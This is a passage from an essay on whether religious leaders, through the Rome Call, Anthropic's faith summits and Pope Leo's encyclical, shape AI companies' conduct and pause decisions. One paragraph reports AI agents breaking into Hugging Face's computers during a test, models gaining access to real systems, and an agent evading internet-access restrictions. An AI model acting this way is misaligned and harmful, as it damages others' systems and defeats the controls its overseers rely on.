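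It is hard to say whether the Call changed what the companies did. Microsoft had published six very similar principles in 2018, and Cisco had published a list in 2022, two years before it signed. If the companies follow the Call's principles, they may only be following their own. The similarity may even mean that the companies influenced the Call more than it influenced them.

In June 2020, less than four months after signing the Rome Call, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition, and Microsoft announced that it would not sell the technology to American police until Congress regulated it. Both companies would very likely have done this without the Call, because they were responding to the protests after a policeman killed George Floyd. Amazon, which had not signed, responded to the same protests by suspending police use of its own software that week.

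Other evidence is less favorable. In 2023 Microsoft laid off the team that helped its designers apply its ethical principles, though it kept a separate office for responsible AI. In November 2025, about two weeks after the Future of Life Institute launched its Statement on Superintelligence, which some religious leaders signed, Microsoft announced a team to build what Mustafa Suleyman calls "humanist superintelligence". He says it will stay under human control. The announcement did not break the Rome Call, because the Call does not address superintelligence.

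### Anthropic and its religious advisers

Anthropic appears to have consulted religious thinkers more widely than its rivals. In March 2026 it held a summit with Christian leaders, the first of a series. beSpacific's *Anthropic Asks Christian Leaders for Help Steering Claude’s Spiritual Development*, which reproduces part of a Washington Post report, describes senior employees becoming visibly emotional about how AI might turn out. A meeting in late April included Jews, Hindus, Sikhs, Latter-day Saints and Greek Orthodox Christians. By 19 May the company had spoken to scholars and clergy from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, according to Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026).

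The employees may well have been sincere, but the advisers could not tell what their advice would change. One participant told Scientific American that everyone had listened with interest, but there was also the question of "what do we do with this information now that we have it". The organisers of the separate "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable had a more definite aim. Joanna Shields, a former technology executive and British minister who helped to launch it, wanted an eventual "set of norms or principles" that companies would abide by (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), though she did not mean enforceable rules.

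In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*, delivered at the encyclical's launch, Olah (2026) said that every leading AI laboratory, including his own, faces pressures that can conflict with doing the right thing. He named commercial survival, the wish to stay at the frontier of research, geopolitics, pride and ambition, and asked for "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend". Wagman (2026), in *Pope and Anthropic agree AI companies cannot govern alone*, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called AI companies themselves "the next tier of risk".

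Olah described the competition objection from inside the industry, but the help he asked for would not resolve it. He asked the Church to think about how to share the gains of AI with the world's poor, what human flourishing would look like among machines, and what AI models are. All three questions arise after somebody has decided to build AI. He also said Anthropic had found a conviction among religious leaders that "if this technology is coming, it must go well". The signers of the Joint Statement would dispute the premise that it is coming. OSV News noted a stark difference between the industry Olah described and what Leo had asked for.

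### The pledge and the pauses of 2026

Three months before that speech, Anthropic had shown how strong these pressures are. As Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate in February 2026, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The new position makes sense in the first game, where a laboratory that stops alone gets nothing. Its critics could reply that a promise to stop matters most when it is hard to keep. The March summit came too late to influence the decision.

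In July, agents built by OpenAI broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models gained access to real computer systems, and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI stopped more of its training after another agent evaded restrictions on internet access, and Reuters reported that it had also shelved the release of a new model.

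These pauses count against the claim that no company will stop while its rivals continue. But they were short and partial, and each company was dealing with a fault in its own systems. A laboratory whose agents are breaking into other people's computers has good reason to stop out of self-interest alone, and stopping then is very different from giving up a product that appears to work.

AI developers also asked for a more general slowdown. Christian reports that by late September nearly 1,400 employees of leading companies, including Amodei, had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement, asking the American government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. On 12 September Amodei published an essay proposing outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordination within the industry, and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's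 commitment to admit evaluators. The evaluators could tell each company whether the other was keeping its word, a kind of check that Leo left out of paragraph 110. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down, although his company had delayed a model over safety concerns. If he holds to that view, his scepticism could lead the others to keep building.

Religious leaders spoke before the developers did. Wysocki (2026), in *What Pope Leo has said about an ‘A.I. pause’*, points out that Leo was discussing a pause long before the September uproar. The encyclical came out in May, and the Rome Declaration, which called for a coordinated slowdown, came out about two weeks before the developers' statement. But this order is weak evidence that religious leaders influenced the developers, who were worried about machines that automate research. The break-ins also gave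 their companies non-religious reasons to stop.

The evidence of influence in the opposite direction is clearer. Leo was responding to experts' warnings when he spoke to reporters on his flight home from France on 28 September, and he said the warnings were not "fake news". According to Dulle (2026), in *Pope Leo is not ‘in panic mode’ about an A.I. catastrophe*, he was not "in panic mode" but thought that people "can't just sit back". Matthew Harvey Sanders, whose company makes a Catholic question-answering program, told Christian that the executives' warnings were reasonable and overdue. Brian Patrick Green, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, said that the judgment of people close to the technology deserved respect. Green may be right about the warnings, but he belongs to a Vatican working group on AI ethics and had attended Anthropic's March summit, so his support is not an independent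 religious verdict on them.

### The American government

The people who could penalise every American laboratory do not want to. President Trump told the United Nations on 22 September that he planned to encourage AI, "not rein it in", although most Americans tell pollsters that it is moving too fast. *Pope Leo's Warning About AI Weapons Reveals a Wider Divide* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax" and insisted that America keep its lead over China. He has therefore adopted one half of what Moore and Rodriguez asked for and shown little interest in the other.

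On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. The accord is a moral limit of a sort, but it does not stop the companies from building anything. A few days earlier the United States and China had agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents and to begin a regular dialogue. That could help each side predict what the other will do, though neither gained a right to inspect the other's laboratories.

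The Vatican has tried to reach people who can make rules. In August Leo spoke to Catholic politicians at a meeting of the International Catholic Legislators Network on "Challenges, Chances and Control" (*Address of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV to Participants in the Meeting*, 2026). In September Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's secretary of state, told the United Nations that a select few must not control such powerful tools. At the Vatican's October meeting with the Future of Life Institute, participants discussed how to turn ethical principles into rules and institutional guarantees, according to 24 Chasa's *Ватиканът събра водещи световни експерти по изкуствен интелект*. Stuart Russell told them that leading developers are trying to build superhuman machines while admitting that success could well kill everyone. None of this has yet produced a binding limit in any country with a leading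 laboratory.

### Whether religious leaders should sign with companies

Some critics think religious leaders do harm when they appear beside executives. They argue that a company that signs a declaration gets a photograph with a cardinal and gives up nothing it wanted to keep, and that legislators who see the photograph may conclude the industry is dealing with the problem. The philosopher Carissa Véliz made a related point when she told Scientific American that religious language about AI can make honest conversation harder. The Rome Call gives the critics some support, since Microsoft and IBM signed it more than six years ago and it is difficult to name a decision either company made because of it.

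Defenders reply that critics can hold a company to a public promise. This sometimes works. Microsoft's terms of service forbid customers from using its products for mass surveillance of civilians. In August 2025 *The Guardian* and its partners reported that an Israeli military unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft investigated and cut off some of the unit's services the following month. The journalists could point to the company's own rule, which was specific enough for anyone to see that a customer had broken it.

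Anthropic's pledge was also specific, which is why reporters noticed when it disappeared. But Anthropic could change the pledge on its own. No single company can change the Rome Call, though its principles are so general that only very bad behavior would clearly break them. Religious leaders would gain more from a promise as precise as Anthropic's and as hard to change as the Call. For example, a company might promise not to start a training run above a stated size until named outsiders had published their assessment, and to get the Pontifical Academy's consent before changing the terms.

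The Academy could also publish a yearly account of what each signatory had done and remove those that broke their commitments. So far it has asked companies to join but has not routinely checked whether they comply. Removal would embarrass Cisco or IBM, which sell to hospitals and governments. It would hardly deter a laboratory that expected superintelligence to be worth trillions of dollars, because in the game losing a signature would amount to a fine of much less than 1. Removal might still influence voters and legislators, who could then impose a larger fine.
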